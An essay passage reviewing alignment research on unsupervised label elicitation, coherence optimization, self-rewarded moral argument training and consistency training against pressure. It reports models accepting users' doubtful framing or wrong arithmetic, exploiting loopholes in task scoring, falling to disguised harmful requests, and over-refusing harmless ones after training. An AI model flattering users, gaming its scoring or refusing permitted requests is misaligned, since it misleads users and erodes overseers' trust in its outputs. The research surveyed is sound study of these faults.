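Canavan and colleagues also mixed math solutions with political claims that have no objectively correct answer, for example that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental to personal liberty. They wanted very high scores for correct solutions, very low scores for incorrect ones and middling scores for the political claims. They measured the share of the variation in all the scores that came from the math. This share is 100 percent if every political claim gets the same middling score, and 50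 percent if the political and math scores are distributed alike. It was below 60 percent for every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method, even though some were good at telling correct math from incorrect. If both groups have the same average score, a share below 60 percent means that the political scores were spread out more than four fifths as widely as the math scores. The share can also be low because a method gives one group much higher scores than the other, and contrast-consistent search did separate the two groups.

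This test assumes that a judge should be unsure about every normative claim. Someone who thinks that some political claims are simply right would reject that assumption and might welcome confident scores. But she would want the confidence to come from good reasons, and these methods don't distinguish a claim that is right from one that the model associates with a familiar point of view.

Unsupervised methods can also struggle when nearly all the examples are of one kind. When at least 99 percent of the training sequences of computer commands were safe, no unsupervised method was good at telling safe sequences from malicious ones. An examiner looking for rare misconduct by an AI would face the same imbalance without knowing how severe it was.

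Canavan and colleagues tried combining many probes, and combining unsupervised methods with labels from an easy task. Both sometimes helped, but neither did so reliably. They warn that these failures can go unnoticed, since people will most want such methods where they have no correct labels to check the results against.

### Where the information comes from

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why such methods work when they do. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a pretrained model gives to the whole set. The model predicts the first answer, then the second given the first, and so on. The order makes no difference if the predictions obey the rules of probability. A more coherent set of answers also takes fewer bits to encode using the model's predictions. Mutual predictability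 is a similar measure in which the model predicts each answer from all the others, not just the earlier ones.

In their example, 30 percent of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70 percent never use it, and split evenly among four combinations: mustard or something else on the burger, with ketchup or something else on the fries. Each combination then has 17.5 percent, so mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair of answers, because coherence selects the most common whole set. But more people put mustard on burgers (35 percent) and ketchup on fries (35 percent) than put mayonnaise on either, so someone who wanted to match a random person on as many questions as possible should answer mustard and ketchup.

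According to Qiu and colleagues, the pretrained model is the source of the supervision in these supposedly unsupervised methods. It was trained on vast amounts of text, much of it accurate, so it gives a low probability to a set of answers that contradicts well-known facts. They prove that, among methods that penalize answers for being hard to describe, one guaranteed minimum for accuracy is highest when the model used for the description is closest to the process that produced the right answers. They conclude that a pretrained model is the natural choice, but they note that the result concerns only the worst case and that they haven't compared their method with the alternatives in practice.

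Choosing answers for coherence improved a small model's math. Over 40 rounds in which the model generated new answers based on its other answers, its average accuracy rose from 24.9 to 35.6 percent. Pushing coherence too far sometimes made the text unnatural, and in early trials the answers sometimes fell into a narrow pattern.

This account fits the experiments well. Farquhar and colleagues' theorems show that consistency alone doesn't rule out any labelling, so something else has to determine the labels. In Internal Coherence Maximization, it is how well the labels fit together according to the pretrained model. In mathematics, the resulting labels are often correct. In the film reviews with Alice's opinion, the probes followed whatever was salient in the activations and copied Alice.

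### What this means for value labels

On moral questions, the model's predictions about which labels go together may mostly reflect common opinion. Suppose a pretrained model has to say whether it is wrong to eat meat and whether it is wrong to wear leather. It assigns a probability of 70 percent to answering no to both, 20 percent to answering yes to both, and 5 percent to each mixed pair. A no to one question then makes a no to the other 93 percent likely, and a yes makes a yes 80 percent likely. Both matching pairs are highly consistent, but the more popular one scores higher. If eating meat and wearing leather are in fact wrong, the search will choose two false labels, and the score will not reveal the error.

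The theorem doesn't help here, because it defines an accurate answer as one that matches what the process behind the data would produce. For arithmetic, we can treat that process as the one that gives the correct sums. For ethics, a pretrained model learns from what people have written, so being accurate in this sense means predicting people's opinions well.

The evidence for value labels has the same limitation. When Wen and colleagues tested labels for helpful and harmless replies, they took the majority view of four people as the right answer. Using its own labels, the model predicted that majority better than a model trained on one person's opinion at a time. This is useful to a company that wants its product to suit most users, but it can't show that the majority was right.

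Wen and colleagues also used a version of their method to help train an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, with no human labels for which replies were better. On average it matched an assistant trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on math and code. Another Anthropic model, trained to score replies for the company's own products, did the grading, so the result shows agreement with the company's standard, which its developers could have chosen for good or bad reasons. Wen and colleagues say people would still have to write the principles for such an assistant and check that the model interprets them as intended.

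Common opinion is often right, so it is useful to have an easy way to recover common views, such as that honesty is less harmful than lying. But the search could miss correct views that are unusual, such as a moral reformer's, for the same reason it missed the preference for poems about the sun. That preference was perfectly consistent, but nothing directed the search toward it.

Qiu and colleagues suggest replacing the pretrained model with one that developers have already trained to have good values. Deceptive answers would then get a low probability, which would lower the coherence of any set that included them. But the values would come from whoever trained that model, and the coherence search would only spread them to more questions. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that even a small flaw in the model's values could lead to arbitrarily bad results.

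They are more optimistic about coherence as a route to moral progress. In their view, people recognized that slavery was wrong because it was inconsistent with principles of innate human rights. But a society could remove that inconsistency either by condemning slavery or by denying that enslaved people had those rights, as many defenders of slavery did. A model trained only on the writings of a slaveholding society would choose whichever made the whole set of answers more probable, and that would depend on what was in those writings.

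## A model rewarded for its own moral arguments

Searching for coherent labels mostly spreads what a model already associates with good answers. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried another way to improve a model's moral judgment. They rewarded it for arguing well, hypothesizing that a model that argues better will also judge better. After training, reordering the options changed the model's verdicts less often, but the model did no better on the tests meant to show whether those verdicts were sound.

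### Fifty-six comparisons for each prompt

The training needed dilemmas without an easy compromise. A larger Google model, Gemma 4 31B, extracted 185 dilemmas from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*, and translated each into a premise and two duties in formal logic. The program Z3 then checked whether a person in that situation could fulfill either duty but not both, and 156 dilemmas passed.

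In one example, a child is starving and her uncle has no legal way to get food. He has a duty to take a loaf of bread if the child is starving and a duty not to take it. The check treats both duties as absolute, so it can't show which should take priority or express that a child's life matters more than a loaf. The translation is also easy to get wrong. The researchers gave the extracting model a version of this example to copy, in which the premise already states that the man took the bread. This makes the duty not to take it impossible to fulfill, so their own example would fail the check.

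The researchers paired each dilemma with five schools of ethics (Kantian, utilitarian, virtue, care and social contract), which made 780 prompts. For each prompt, a much smaller model, Gemma 4 4B, wrote eight arguments from that school's point of view. The same model then compared all 28 pairs of arguments in both orders, for 56 comparisons per prompt. If its preference changed with the order, they called this a presentation flip and counted the pair as a tie.

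From these comparisons they estimated a strength s for each argument. They modeled the chance that argument i beats argument j as

e^(s_i) / (e^(s_i) + ν e^(s_j)),

where ν is greater than 1 and the remaining probability goes to a tie. If ν were 2, two equally strong arguments would each win a third of the time and tie a third of the time. Training reinforced an argument if its strength, minus a penalty for length, exceeded the average for the other seven.

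All eight arguments came from the same school of ethics, so the model never had to choose between a utilitarian answer and a Kantian one. Two of the eight could reach opposite verdicts, and the better-argued one would win. The reward therefore favored right verdicts only if they are easier to argue for. The model was fairly good at judging arguments. On 15,000 pairs written by people, it agreed with human raters in 78.5 percent of the cases where it made the same choice whichever argument came first. But the raters were scoring the quality of the arguments, so this agreement doesn't show that the model could recognize right verdicts.

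### Steadier verdicts, no better judgment

The table compares the model before and after training. The last two columns show the untrained model with four worked examples in its prompt, either chosen to demonstrate the desired behavior or picked at random.

| | Before training | After training | Chosen examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips when the options are reordered | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
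| Clears both narrators of one quarrel | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% | 48.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% | 81.4% |
| Gives hedged, indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | – | – |

The first row covers 680 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. The model rarely flipped on clear-cut ones, even before training. The next three rows use posts from the role-swap test of Reddit quarrels. Accepting a user's framing means taking a doubtful premise for granted. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, someone who has had bad falls and a near miss with a car while longboarding asks how to become more fearless, and the model offers tips.

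The model scored its own answers for whether they accepted the framing, and the rate it reported is unreliable. Gemma 4 31B scored 54.3 percent of the same answers as accepting the framing before training and 58.6 percent after. The two sets of scores agree only in showing an increase. The fall on fables doesn't depend on a scorer, and the 95 percent interval for its size runs from 1.5 to 4.8 points.

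The model clearly learned a tone of voice, using "must" and "should" far more and "because" less, whichever school of ethics the prompt assigned. Its answers grew from 780 words to 1,078, while the reasoning it wrote beforehand shrank from 392 words to 265. Of all the stylistic features measured, "must" and "should" were associated with the highest rewards.

### Why reordering is the cheapest test to pass

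In a simple model, stronger leanings alone can stop a judge's verdict from flipping when the options swap order. The judge leans toward option X over option Y with strength v and adds 1 in favor of whichever option comes first. With v = 0.5, the total for X is 1.5 when X comes first and −0.5 when it comes second, so the verdict flips. If every leaning is tripled, the totals become 2.5 and 0.5, and the judge picks X both times.

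The same thing happens to a judge who leans the wrong way. With v = −0.5 the verdict flips, but after tripling to v = −1.5 the judge picks Y both times. Before the tripling, the judge flips whenever v is between −1 and 1. Afterwards it flips only when the original v was between −1/3 and 1/3. If the leanings are spread evenly between −1 and 1, tripling them cuts the flips by two thirds without changing which option the judge favors in any case.

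Firmness doesn't help with the other tests. Reordering doesn't change the wording of a case, but in the role-swap test the second narrator tells the story differently. A model that always sides with the narrator, however firmly, will give contradictory verdicts. To pass for the right reason, it has to judge the quarrel independently of who describes it. The fable test requires choosing the correct moral, and firmness doesn't make a choice correct.

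De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to start from the easiest premise to find, which is the one in the prompt. This would explain why acceptance of the user's framing rose with decisiveness, but they haven't tested whether the two rise together during training.

The worked examples support the idea that flips are easy to remove. Four random examples removed more flips than training did, but the model still accepted the user's framing in most of its answers. The chosen examples did better, and they cut the rate of clearing both narrators, which training had barely changed, by 18.5 points. But they also raised the number of clear-cut scenarios the model called irresolvable from 5 to 32 out of 587, and random examples raised it to 103. A model that calls a case irresolvable in both orders presumably hasn't flipped, so some of the added steadiness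 may come from declining to judge.

### Two variations and a worse judge

The researchers trained two more versions, each with one change to the design. One applied the training to the model's reasoning and not just its answers, as in the main run. The other used dilemmas invented by a model instead of dilemmas from novels. Both versions flipped about as rarely as the main one, within a point, and cleared the two narrators more often, by 3.7 and 4.6 points. Training the reasoning recovered about two thirds of the loss on fables but raised acceptance of the user's framing by another 5.8 points.

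The same model wrote and judged the arguments, so training also changed how it judged. On the 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments, its presentation flips rose from 29.9 to 38.5 percent. Including ties, the share of pairs it left undecided rose from 33.5 to 47.3 percent. When it decided, it agreed with people as often as before. The flips and ties probably increased because training rewarded the arguments but not consistent judging. The model's verdicts became more consistent while its comparisons of arguments became less consistent, so testing only one of them would have been misleading.

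The researchers used one small model and trained each version only once, so nobody knows how much the results would vary between runs. The dilemmas came from four nineteenth-century Western novels. No version used a separate, fixed judge, so the changes may come from rewarding good arguments in general rather than from self-judging.

The measures of sound judgment are also disputable. Accepting a user's framing is often reasonable, and human advisers did so in 60 percent of their answers to open-ended questions in an early version of Cheng and colleagues' work. Each fable has a single reference moral, though a reader could often defend another. *MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025), the source of the fable test, found signs that models rely on memorized fables and on the position of the options, so part of a three-point fall could be weaker recall. It is therefore hard to say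 that the model's moral judgment got worse. These doubts matter less for the claim that reordering is a poor guide to the rest, because flips halved while none of the other three measures clearly improved.

### Training a model to ignore pressure

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues got steadier verdicts as a by-product, but other researchers train for consistency directly, teaching a model to give the same answer with and without irrelevant pressure in the prompt. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) pair a plain question, such as what 2 + 2 is, with a version in which the user says he likes the answer 5. They record the model's answer to the plain question, then train the model to give that answer to the second version. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) introduced this method, which needs no labeled correct answers, in *Bias-Augmented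 Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. Irpan and colleagues also tried a variant that matches the model's internal activations on the two prompts instead of its answers.

Both methods made models less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer. On one test, the original method also cut the success rate of disguised harmful requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8 to 2.9 percent, but the model then refused many more harmless requests that looked dangerous.

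The method uses the model's own reply to the plain question as the target answer. People decide which additions to the question are irrelevant and which plain replies are worth copying. For harmful requests, Irpan and colleagues kept only the cases where the model had refused the plain version. They warn that without such a filter, the method could make a model consistently unsafe.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when the plain replies are bad. They deliberately gave models a fault, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. One group of models had learned to confirm users' arithmetic even when it was wrong. The activation method made this fault 18.8 percentage points more common on average, and the original method 10.0 points, though the second result varied a lot between runs. The same two methods cut another fault,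 exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored, by about 50 points. Their explanation is that consistency training tends to remove faults that come and go with the wording and to strengthen those that persist. The arithmetic fault was already present in many of the plain replies, so the training copied it. A moral error that a model makes however the question is phrased would be the kind that consistency training tends to strengthen.

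Chua and colleagues' method also can't be applied directly to presentation flips, because every list of options has some order, so there is no plain version to copy. An examiner could pick one order as the reference, but that would teach the model whatever verdict that order happened to produce.

### When the user is right

Pressure on a model sometimes pushes it toward the right answer. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained two small models with four consistency methods and then gave them hints that were sometimes correct. Correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones. All four training objectives are lowest when the model ignores the hint, so they don't teach it when to follow one. The effect also depended on where the hint appeared. After two of the methods, a wrong hint at the end of the prompt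 kept more than 90% of its influence.

Whether ignoring hints is an improvement depends on who is more reliable. Let the model be right with probability p on its own, let hints be right with probability x, and let the model follow a hint with probability f whether or not it is correct. Its accuracy with hints is then

(1 − f)p + fx.

Perfect consistency training reduces f, the share of hints the model follows, to zero, so the model's accuracy becomes p, its accuracy without hints. The training therefore helps when x, the share of hints that are right, is below p and hurts when x is above it. For example, a model that is right 60 percent of the time without hints and follows half of its hints scores 70 percent if 80 percent of the hints are right. After training, it scores 60 percent.

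Gupta and colleagues tried to make one of the methods more selective by using the correct answers to choose what the model should copy, but this mostly weakened the whole effect. They cite an experiment by Qian Wang and colleagues that rewarded models for correct answers while half the hints were right, and those models kept their performance when the hint was correct. That approach requires someone to know the answers, but *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't. It trains only how often a chosen behavior occurs, such as agreeing with the user, and doesn't constrain the rest of the reply. The target is still the model's own rate on a reference prompt.

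Pressure is harder to identify on moral questions. If a user adds that his sister thinks he behaved badly, he may be seeking reassurance or reporting the opinion of someone who was there. Training a model to ignore the remark assumes that it has no bearing on the verdict. That assumption is a moral judgment of the kind Broome needed to decide whether Maurice's two evenings at home were equally good.
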